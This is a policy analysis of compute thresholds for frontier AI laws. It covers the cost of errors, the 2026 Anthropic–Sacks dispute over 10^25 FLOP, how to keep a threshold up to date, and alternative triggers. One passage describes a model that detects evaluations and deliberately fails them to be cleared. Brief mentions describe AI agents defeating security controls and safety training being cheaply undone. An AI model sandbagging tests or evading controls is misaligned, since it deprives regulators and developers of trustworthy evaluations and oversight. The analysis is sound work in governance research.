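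## Where should the line be drawn when the two errors differ in cost?

The best compute threshold depends on the duty it triggers. A low threshold is justified when the duty is cheap and prevents a lot of harm. If the duty is expensive, the threshold should be higher, because a low one would also impose that expense on developers of harmless models. In 2026 Anthropic and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, disagreed over whether federal duties should begin at 10^25 FLOP. Their dispute is largely about what those duties would cost and who would pay.

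### A cut-off based on the costs of error

Let p be the probability that a model is hazardous, given its training compute. Let F be the cost of imposing a duty on a harmless model, and M the cost of failing to impose it on a hazardous one. Covering the model risks a false alarm, and leaving it out risks a miss:

expected cost of covering = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of leaving out = p × M

The regulator should cover the model when leaving it out has the higher expected cost, which is when:

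p > F / (F + M)

Suppose M is 100 units. For a light duty, such as filing a report, F might be 1, so the cut-off is 1 / 101, or about 1 percent. For a heavy duty, such as waiting for government approval before release, F might be 50, so the cut-off is 50 / 150, or about 33 percent.

In the earlier example of 40 models, half of the 12 models above the threshold were hazardous, as were four of the 28 below it, or 14 percent. Since 14 percent is above the cut-off for reporting but below the cut-off for approval, all 40 developers should file reports, but only the 12 above the threshold should need approval. The total costs agree:

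| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Total cost of errors, reporting | Total cost of errors, approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover no models | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cover the 12 above the threshold | 4 | 6 | 406 | 700 |
| Cover all 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1,500 |

To convert a cut-off into FLOP, a regulator also needs to know how quickly the probability of hazard rises with compute. Suppose a model trained with 10^27 FLOP is as likely to be hazardous as not, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of hazard by a fixed amount. The threshold belongs where the odds equal F / M, which is 1 to 100 for reporting and 1 to 2 for approval:

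| Rise in the odds of hazard for ten times the compute | Threshold for reporting | Threshold for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 10^26 FLOP | 7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |

These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real relationship. But they show that a single threshold suits both duties only if compute predicts hazard very well. In the middle row, a threshold of 10^26 for both duties would be ten times too high for reporting and five times too low for approval. In the bottom row, where compute predicts hazard poorly, the reporting duty would reach models far smaller than any that current laws treat as frontier models.

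The EU already sets a lower threshold for its lighter duties, whereas the American state laws use one threshold for all their duties. In comments to California's working group, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommended combining compute thresholds with tiered requirements and exemptions.

### How much harm a duty prevents

M includes only the harm the duty would prevent, which may be a small part of the harm a hazardous model could do. A report can help stop an attack only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary that broadly supports SB 53, warns that the law's reporting duties could become a formality because large developers must file quarterly summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed.

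If reporting averts only 3 of the 100 units of harm, its cut-off rises from 1 percent to 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 percent. The 28 models below the threshold, of which 14 percent are hazardous, should then be exempt. If reporting averts only half a unit, the cut-off is 67 percent, and it isn't worthwhile even for the 12 models above the threshold. A light duty therefore justifies a low threshold only if it averts enough harm.

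Developers' existing practices reduce both F and M. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar ones. Requiring these companies to continue costs them little, but it also prevents little harm unless they would otherwise have stopped. The requirement mainly affects developers that don't yet follow these practices, and they also face the largest new costs.

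Applying the rule requires an estimate of p. The evidence on compute and hazard supports only a rough one, but that is sometimes enough. For example, if between 2 and 10 percent of models near 10^25 FLOP are hazardous, a duty with a 1 percent cut-off is worthwhile and one with a 33 percent cut-off is not.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals written mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, provided they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to:

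- test for dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research
- publish a safety framework, and a risk report every six months
- hire an independent evaluator
- protect their models from theft

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks wrote in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

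Both sides have money at stake. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, reports Sacks's charge that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture, meaning it wants rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei replied that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Anthropic would face more duties at 10^25 than at 10^26, because most of its 2026 models fell below the higher figure, according to Sam McCandlish. But it already does much of what it proposes, so the new costs might be larger for its rivals. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, which would benefit from a higher threshold.

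*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would prefer to rely on product liability. Liability needs no compute threshold, so it avoids the basis risk that comes with one. But it pays only after the loss, and no developer could fully compensate the victims of a pandemic.

### How far below the frontier is 10^25?

Sacks's factor of 100 may be right for the very largest training runs, but it is too high for many leading models. The largest runs of 2026 are 30 times the proposed threshold by the earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier are less than ten times the threshold.

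A gap in FLOP between models is also a poor guide to their relative danger unless we know when each was trained. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 can match one that would have taken 10^27 in late 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from April 2025, estimated that no models were above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024. A model near the lower threshold can therefore be far behind today's leaders but more capable than any model available two years ago.

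The same forecast gives rough counts of the models each threshold would cover. Its median estimate for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10^26, and the growth rates it reports imply about 77 above 10^25. For the end of 2028, the median figures are 81 above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25. The lower threshold would therefore cover about three times as many models as the higher one in 2026 and twice as many in 2028. The true counts may be lower, because the forecast relies on outside estimates of compute, which McCandlish says are generally too high for Anthropic.

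### Which developers would each threshold cover?

Sacks is concerned about companies, and one company can release many models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found that fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained a model above 1.5 × 10^25 operations by early 2025. It estimated that training a model with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million. If cost is proportional to compute, a run of 10^25 cost about $10 million then. Cheaper hardware, at the 1.3-fold yearly gain cited earlier, would reduce that to about $6 million after nearly two years.

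Many start-ups can raise $6 million, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier training programme in 2026. Transformer argued in 2024 that compute thresholds spare small companies because compute is so closely tied to cost, and that testing every model for dangerous abilities would be a "death knell" for many start-ups. A 10^25 threshold protects small companies much less now than it did then, so Sacks would be right about a law that relied on 10^25 alone.

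Anthropic's framework covers developers only if they meet a revenue or spending test as well as the compute threshold. The table compares the framework with SB 53 for four hypothetical developers, all of which earn their revenue from AI. The two smaller ones spend less than $1 billion a year on research and development.

| Annual revenue | Largest model | Duties under SB 53 | Duties under Anthropic's framework |
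|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 3 × 10^26 | All | All |
| $2 billion | 5 × 10^25 | None | All |
| $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | None |
| $50 million | 3 × 10^25 | None | None |

The framework is stricter than SB 53 for large companies and more lenient for small ones, even though its compute threshold is lower. The start-up in the last row, the kind of company Sacks says he wants to protect, has no duties under either. The start-up in the third row has duties only under SB 53.

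The framework would also cover some models below its threshold if they came from large developers. A large developer's six-monthly risk report would have to cover every model it offers to outsiders, so a company with one model above 10^25 could not leave out a smaller one.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the leaked bill represents the framework's proposals. If the bill uses the framework's test of company size, Sacks's prediction about most of Silicon Valley would come true only if most of its companies grew very large and trained their own models. He has some reason to say "eventually", because the $500 million figure would rise with inflation but not with the growth of the AI industry.

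Companies that modify other developers' models are a less certain case. The framework's definition of a covered developer leaves open whether a large software company that fine-tunes an open-weight model above 10^25 has "developed" it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 percent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimates that this would cost over $15 million, which few small organisations could afford.

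### What would compliance cost?

The available estimates of compliance cost don't apply well to frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both concern AI systems in general, and the 17 percent figure dates from 2021, before the EU adopted the Act.

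The two estimates also differ greatly at the frontier. If a euro is worth about a dollar, €400,000 is about 7 percent of a $6 million training run but little more than 0.1 percent of a $300 million one. Seventeen percent of $300 million would be $51 million. Neither estimate includes an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk or a security programme strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, which could be the most expensive duties in Anthropic's proposal.

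Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That would be 10 percent of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, and 1 percent for one with $500 million, just enough to meet the framework's test. It would be less than 0.01 percent for Anthropic, which Kahn reported in August was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. The size test protects start-ups, but the smallest covered company would still pay 130 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic.

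Higher costs also give developers more reason to avoid the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that the EU Act's compliance costs encourage companies to escape as many of its requirements as they can, while fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue encourage them to stay within the letter of the law. A company could do both by training a model just below the threshold.

Suppose the duties cost $5 million for each extra model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Under the cut-off rule, they are worthwhile if they avert at least that much expected harm per model. For a disaster that would cost $1 billion, they must reduce its probability by at least 0.5 percentage points. If a model has a 2 percent chance of causing that disaster and the duties prevent one such disaster in ten, the reduction is only 0.2 points, so the duties cost more than they save. For a disaster that would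 cost $10 billion, a reduction of 0.05 points is enough, so the same duties are easily worthwhile.

Sacks's objection is therefore strongest if the likely harms are close to the $1 billion minimum in the state laws. The case for a 10^25 threshold is strongest if models just above it could contribute to a pandemic or something equally destructive. Even then, it supports testing and reporting more clearly than mandatory approval.

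### Blocking a model under the leaked draft

To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove much more than that the model exceeds the compute threshold. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. TechSpot reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge.

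Separating the two decisions makes sense, because blocking a harmless model does far more harm than testing it. But critics objected to how the judge would weigh the errors. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge who followed only this instruction would count F and treat M as zero. The cut-off would then be 100 percent, and the judge would never block a model. In practice the judge would also hear the government's evidence of danger, so the real cut-off would be lower.

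Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. The cut-off rule partly supports this if the block is short. Suppose a permanent ban on a harmless model does 50 units of harm, a few weeks' delay does 5, and either would avert 100 units of harm from a hazardous model. The ban is then justified above a 33 percent chance that the model is hazardous, and the delay above about 5 percent. Anthropic's June framework included a similar option, a temporary order that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft's use of courts as a guard against abuse, but said the bar should not be so high that the government never uses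 the power.

### When a threshold gives false assurance

A compute threshold could make the public's worst outcome worse, as index insurance does for the farmers in Clarke's model, but only if people took fewer precautions because of it. For example, a hospital might skip its own checks on a model, assuming it is safe because the law doesn't classify it as a frontier model.

Clarke's result depends on three premises, which hold to different degrees for a regulator. First, the index must sometimes miss a loss, just as every compute threshold can miss a hazardous model. Second, the buyer must pay a premium even when the contract fails to pay out. The public's equivalent of that premium is whatever protection people give up because they trust the law, which could be nothing. Third, the most extreme version of the result, that the buyer should want no cover at all, assumes a buyer who cares only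 about the worst outcome. A government that reasoned this way would reject a law that prevented most disasters if the law made a single missed model slightly more dangerous.

A government that cares about average harm should ask whether the law's benefits outweigh the effect of relaxing. If people relax only about the models that the law misses, it reduces average harm when:

(1 − miss rate) × share of harm averted > miss rate × proportional increase in harm from relaxing

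If the miss rate is 40 percent and the duty averts half the harm from the models it covers, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The law then does more good than harm unless relaxing makes missed models at least 75 percent more harmful. If the duty averts only 5 percent of the harm, the left side is 0.03, and a 7.5 percent increase cancels the benefit. False assurance is therefore more dangerous with a weak duty than with a strong one, particularly if politicians present the weak duty as a solution.

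Nobody seems to have measured whether compute thresholds make people less cautious, but a law can also remove other protections directly. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If Congress did this while covering only large developers, the start-up in the earlier table, with a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would lose its duties under SB 53 and gain none under federal law, so for that model the public would be worse off than with no federal law.

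Weak evaluations could add to the problem. The June framework suggested that governments explore licensing evaluators, rating them and assigning some to developers at random. According to Hashim, the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Passing such an audit might reassure the public without making a model safer.

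The framework had asked Congress not to override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals, and not to let compliance protect a developer from liability. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised changes after the draft was criticized. Cimino said the new wording would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

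## Can a compute threshold be kept up to date?

None of the four laws' compute thresholds has changed so far. The European Commission can revise the EU's threshold itself, but California's officials can only recommend a change to the state legislature. Even with yearly revisions, a threshold would drift by about half an order of magnitude between updates if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, and by a full order of magnitude if it is tenfold. The time it takes to make a rule could more than double that drift.

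### Who can change the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a *delegated act*, a rule it adopts under powers the Act gives it. It first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the new number becomes law without a vote.

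The AI Act still uses its original compute threshold. The Act was published in July 2024 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). If the threshold was right for some fixed capability then, by December 2026 it was about 14 times too high at a threefold annual rate of progress and about 260 times too high at a tenfold rate.

California twice came close to creating a similar power. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency redefine the covered models by regulation. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency acted. An early version of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power, but only the legislature can now change the threshold. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed the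 attorney general's power to address opponents' concerns and replaced it with a yearly report from the Department of Technology.

New York and Illinois also wrote 10^26 into their statutes, and their legislatures can change it by passing a new law. New York kept the figure when it amended its Act in 2026. Neither law has taken effect yet. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the three state laws, favours mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. But a transparency law also needs an up-to-date definition of who it covers.

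### California's two reviews

California has run two reviews in 2026, and only the one by the Department of Technology has to consider the definition of a frontier model. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's register entry for it, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing in August 2026.

The department's instructions favour raising the threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the statute, which calls for a definition that "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the largest training runs grow, a threshold that follows the frontier has to rise with them, even if models behind the frontier remain dangerous. The department must also align its recommendation with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's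 purposes. If Congress adopted the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic has proposed, this requirement could lower California's threshold.

The department also has little data on which to base a recommended compute threshold. SB 53 requires seven items in every developer's transparency report, including the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute, so officials don't routinely receive that figure.

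The governor's office ran the other review, which the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) started in September after several AI agents had defeated their developers' security controls. The recommendations came out on 18 November. The three that the governor listed in the announcement do not change the definition of a frontier model. But one calls for baseline standards for all AI companies, and if "all" is meant literally, those standards would not depend on the 10^26 compute threshold.

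Within three weeks, on 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25 (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Mowshowitz writes that the bill carries out the review's recommendations and in places goes further, so the lower figure may not have come from the review. The bill would also replace SB 53's revenue test for the heaviest duties, applying them instead to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

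Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). But an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, it would by then be a ninth of what it was when SB 53 began, and cutting the threshold tenfold would almost exactly make up for the drift. If it falls tenfold a year, it would be a hundredth, and the new threshold would already be ten times too high. One auditing group has urged the governor to call a special session, which could shorten the wait.

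### The error between updates

Suppose officials choose a number that is exactly right for a fixed capability on the day they collect their evidence. The rule takes effect D years later and stays in force for T years. If the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of a each year, then just before the next update:

error in orders of magnitude = (T + D) × log10(a)

With yearly revision and no delay, the error reaches 0.48 at a threefold rate and 1.0 at a tenfold rate. Delay increases the error because the threshold is already out of date when it takes effect.

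For the EU, nine months is a reasonable guess at the delay: six to gather evidence and draft the act, and three for Parliament and the Council to object. On 1 June 2026, California's Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments for its first report. A law based on that report would normally take effect 19 months later, on 1 January 2028, although the department can use newer evidence of its own.

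The same figures give a rough miss rate. The results of Mertens and colleagues imply that the compute used for equally capable models has a standard deviation of about 0.63 orders of magnitude. Suppose officials set the threshold low enough to catch 90 percent of the models that have just reached a hazardous capability. By the end of the rule's year in force, it performs like this:

| Delay before the rule takes effect | Error at 3-fold progress | Error at 10-fold progress | Miss rate at 3-fold | Miss rate at 10-fold |
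|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 1.0 | 30% | 62% |
| 9 months | 0.83 | 1.75 | 52% | 93% |
| 19 months | 1.23 | 2.58 | 75% | More than 99% |

These miss rates apply only to models that are just capable enough to be hazardous. The threshold would catch a larger share of more capable models, which usually take more compute.

At a threefold rate, cutting the delay from 19 months to nine removes ten months of drift, while revising the threshold twice as often removes six.

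Officials could also choose a threshold that will be right halfway through its year in force. If they knew the rate of progress, the error would never exceed 0.24 orders of magnitude at a threefold annual rate or 0.5 at a tenfold rate. But with a 19-month delay, they would have to forecast 25 months ahead. If they assumed a threefold rate and the true rate was tenfold, the threshold would be about 12 times too high at the midpoint.

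### Three ways to set the threshold

Instead of revising a fixed number, a law could adjust each model's compute for efficiency, or tie the threshold to the largest training run. Each design needs different data:

| Design | What someone must measure | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| A number revised by officials | The least compute that now produces a hazardous capability | Developers hold the compute figures, and evaluators the test results |
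| Effective compute | How much compute newer methods save | Developers, for their own methods. Outsiders can estimate an industry average |
| A share of the largest known run | The compute used in that run | The developer, and partly its cloud provider |

A numerical threshold that officials revise is the easiest design for developers to follow, because the number is public and stays the same between revisions. It fails if officials act late, or if they keep adjusting a measure that no longer works, as the United States did with its export limit on supercomputers.

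*Effective compute.* The law would multiply each model's training compute by an efficiency factor:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

Suppose the factor is 1 in 2026 and triples each year, so it is 9 in 2028. A model trained in 2028 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the whole industry has a single factor, applying it has the same effect as cutting the ordinary threshold to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, except that it needs no new legislation.

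Legislators already adjust dollar amounts this way. SB 1047, for example, would have raised its own every year in line with California's consumer price index. However, no statistics office seems to publish an index of algorithmic efficiency, and researchers' estimates of the improvement range from 1.57-fold to about 60-fold a year. Over three years, those rates compound to a factor of between about 4 and more than 200,000. A legislature that wrote one of them into law would be taking a side in a scientific dispute, and a company with a model near the threshold would have good grounds to challenge the choice.

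An industry-wide factor also does not account for differences between developers. A regulator could instead calculate a factor for each model by training some small models with the developer's methods and others with a standard set of older methods. If the older methods need 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain score and the developer's need 2 × 10^19, the factor is 5, and a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 1.5 × 10^26.

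The result depends on the size of the small models, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. It also depends on the test, since a developer whose data are especially good for mathematics would get a higher factor on a mathematics test than on a biology test. The developer would also have to reveal its methods or do the measurement itself, and it would gain from a low result. The regulator would then mostly be measuring capability and converting it into FLOP, which gives up much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

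*A share of the largest known run.* The law would cover any model that took more than, say, a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date:

threshold = share × compute of the largest known run

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run is 3 × 10^25 FLOP when that run uses 3 × 10^26. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, so does the threshold, and the number of covered models stays about the same as long as smaller developers' runs grow at the same pace. Updating the threshold this way doesn't require an estimate of algorithmic progress.

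The weakness is that one company can change the threshold for everybody else. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise tenfold and its competitors' models might no longer be covered, however capable they were. This could happen even if the new model were no better than theirs, as the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 shows. A secret run causes the opposite error by leaving the threshold too low.

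The threshold could also move while a developer was training a model, so the developer would not know in advance whether the law applied. That conflicts with one of the Department of Technology's five criteria, that developers should be able to find out as early as possible. Publishing the threshold once a year, based on the previous year's largest run, would solve this but would delay updates somewhat.

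A relative threshold also moves the wrong way for a fixed hazard, because it rises while algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to produce that hazard. If the threshold grows fivefold a year and the compute needed falls by a factor of three, after three years the threshold will be more than 3,000 times too high, compared with 27 times for an unrevised threshold.

### Raising the threshold or lowering it

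A fixed threshold covers more developers each year, which is the main argument for raising it. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, warns of "scope creep" as cheaper computing and continued investment bring more models above 10^26. If the forecast of model counts cited earlier is right, regulators with the same staff would have less than a third as much time for each model at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026, and many of the added models would be well behind the leaders. The Reason Foundation argues that SB 53's value depends on California continuing to update its definition of "frontier".

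The argument for lowering the threshold is that models behind the frontier may also be dangerous, as stated in SB 53's findings. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude models suggests that the current threshold does not cover even all the leading models.

The arguments for raising a compute threshold over time and for lowering it can both be right, because some hazards depend on a model reaching a fixed level of skill and others on it being ahead of society's defences. A legislature could set two thresholds, with a rising one for expensive duties such as outside audits and a falling one for biological testing alone.

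Legislators also have to decide how long to wait for evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench a bad policy and acting too late may leave the public exposed. The dilemma is milder for a compute threshold than for most rules if officials can reverse a change quickly. If the Commission lowered its threshold and found nothing dangerous among the newly covered models, it could raise the threshold again by delegated act, while California would need another bill to do so.

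### When lowering stops working

A falling threshold eventually covers training runs that are too small and too numerous to watch. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days on chips that each achieve 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and a hazardous capability first takes 10^26 FLOP. To keep covering that capability, the threshold has to fall on this schedule:

| Threshold | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Reached after, at 3-fold progress | Reached after, at 10-fold progress |
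|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | Now | Now |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 8.4 years | 4 years |

A cluster of 32,000 chips is a large industrial site, and its owner, power supplier and chipmaker all know it exists. Many universities and medium-sized companies could assemble 32 chips, and three would fit in an office. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

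Lowering the threshold also increases the number of models it covers. The same forecast implies about three times as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26 at the end of 2026. If that ratio held for each further tenfold reduction, there would be roughly 800 models above 10^23. The true figure is probably higher because small runs are much cheaper.

According to Barnett, a training threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters that governments monitor and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Lowering the threshold restores the second condition but weakens the first. Developers might also split a large run across many small, permitted clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or reducing their maximum size, but a smaller maximum makes monitoring more intrusive.

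Barnett is considering an international ban, under which a single hidden run could be a disaster. He notes that comprehensive monitoring may be less relevant to laws based on reporting, like those in the three American states. Such a law can set a lower threshold because it relies on developers to report their own runs, and most established companies would. It would still miss developers who didn't know about the duty or chose to ignore it, and the state would have little chance of finding a run on 32 chips. Somewhere between 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP, a threshold probably starts to affect only developers who are willing to comply. At the rates in the table, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP today would reach that range in two to about six years.

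The other way to keep a threshold effective is to slow the progress that erodes it. Barnett's plan would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. He points out that relatively few people can now advance the frontier, which makes a secret programme harder to staff. Such restrictions go far beyond any law in force, and they would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

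## Would other triggers track the risk better?

Testing a model for dangerous skills tracks the risk more closely than measuring its training compute, but testing costs more and its results come later. Every other trigger that lawmakers have proposed also misses some hazardous models, though not always the ones that compute misses. A law that combines triggers can therefore catch more hazardous models, unless the triggers all miss the same ones.

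### How insurers reduce basis risk

One remedy is to measure something closer to the loss. The average yield in the zone around a farm reflects pests and hail as well as drought, and in Shenoy and Korb's model it was a better index than rainfall as long as the zones were small.

Another option is to add a second trigger at a different scale. *Managing basis risk with multiscale index insurance* (Elabed, Bellemare and colleagues, 2013) studies a contract for cotton farmers in Mali that pays only if yields are low both in the farmer's own cooperative and in the wider district. The cooperative's yield is close to the farmer's own, but its members could lower it on purpose. They could hardly lower the whole district's yield, so the district trigger protects the insurer. In simulations, demand was about 40 percent higher than for a conventional index contract at the same price.

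Insurers can also inspect a farm on request. Flatnes and Carter proposed this for rice farmers in Tanzania. Insurers would base most payouts on a satellite index, and farmers who thought it had missed a loss could ask for an audit. In the earlier example of Clarke's model, the index missed four of every ten losses. If farmers asked for an audit after three of those four and the inspectors confirmed the losses, the miss rate would fall from 40 to 10 percent. The insurer still wouldn't have to visit most farms.

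| Insurers' remedy | Nearest equivalent in AI law | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| A closer index | Tests of dangerous skills, or a capability score | The result is available only once there is a model to test |
| A second trigger at another scale | The developer's revenue or spending, added to the model's compute | Laws use it mainly to spare small companies, not to prevent manipulation |
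| An audit on request | Officials designate a model that is below the threshold | The developer of a missed model has no reason to ask |

A farmer asks for an audit in the hope of being paid, but a developer whose hazardous model the law doesn't cover benefits from keeping quiet, so someone else has to report it.

### The alternatives to compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised legislators to plan for replacing a metric as well as for updating its value. These are the main candidates:

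| Trigger | What it measures | When the result is known | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Success at particular dangerous tasks | Late in training or afterwards | The developer, and the government if its own staff do the testing |
| Composite capability index | Performance on many benchmarks, as one score | After training | Whoever runs the benchmarks |
| Pre-training loss | How well the model predicts a fixed set of text | During pre-training, with a forecast beforehand | The developer, at little expense |
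| Developer's size | Revenue or research spending | From company accounts | The developer, at little expense |
| Number of users | People or businesses that use the model | After release | The company that hosts the model |
| Incident reports | Harm or near misses | After the event | The victims, then the developer |
| Official designation | Officials' judgement of all the evidence | After an alert or investigation | The regulator, and a developer that contests the decision |

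### Capability evaluations

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, agrees that regulating by capability would be more direct. Governments use compute because they often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, when it may already have caused harm or been stolen. Developers can shorten the delay by testing unfinished models, but someone still has to decide which models to test, and they usually decide by compute.

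Evaluators can also miss an ability the model has. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1 percent of independent attempts. Evaluators who make 50 attempts have a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.99^50), while a criminal who makes 1,000 is almost certain to see at least one. In 2024 the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* raised a similar concern about the UK's AI Safety Institute, which seemed to have had only shallow access to that model before its release. Users have more time than evaluators and can apply techniques discovered after the test.

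Repeating a test does not help if the model recognises it and changes its behaviour. Suppose a model can complete a task 60 percent of the time, but in a third of the tests it detects the evaluation and deliberately fails. Evaluators will then record a success rate of about 40 percent, however many times they repeat the test. If the law's cut-off is 50 percent, they will wrongly clear the model.

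A law would also have to specify the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework relied on methods that do not yet exist, including methods for evaluating severe risks. A test result also applies only to the version of the model that evaluators tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an open-weight model for less than $200 of compute. Evaluators can account for this by testing models without their safeguards, but they would still miss skills that somebody adds later.

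False alarms are also possible. A model may correctly answer every question about growing a pathogen and still be little help to an amateur who cannot do the laboratory work.

### A composite capability index

A single capability score would spare legislators from writing a separate test for every danger. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the US government use a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index to adjust how much compute companies must set aside for outside customers and for safety work. Some of the benchmarks would be private, which would make it harder for developers to train their models for the test.

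The score has a clear advantage over compute because algorithmic progress does not make it out of date. If developers can reach the same capability next year with a tenth of the compute, its score stays the same. A regulator would have to revise the cut-off only for hazards that depend on how good society's defences are.

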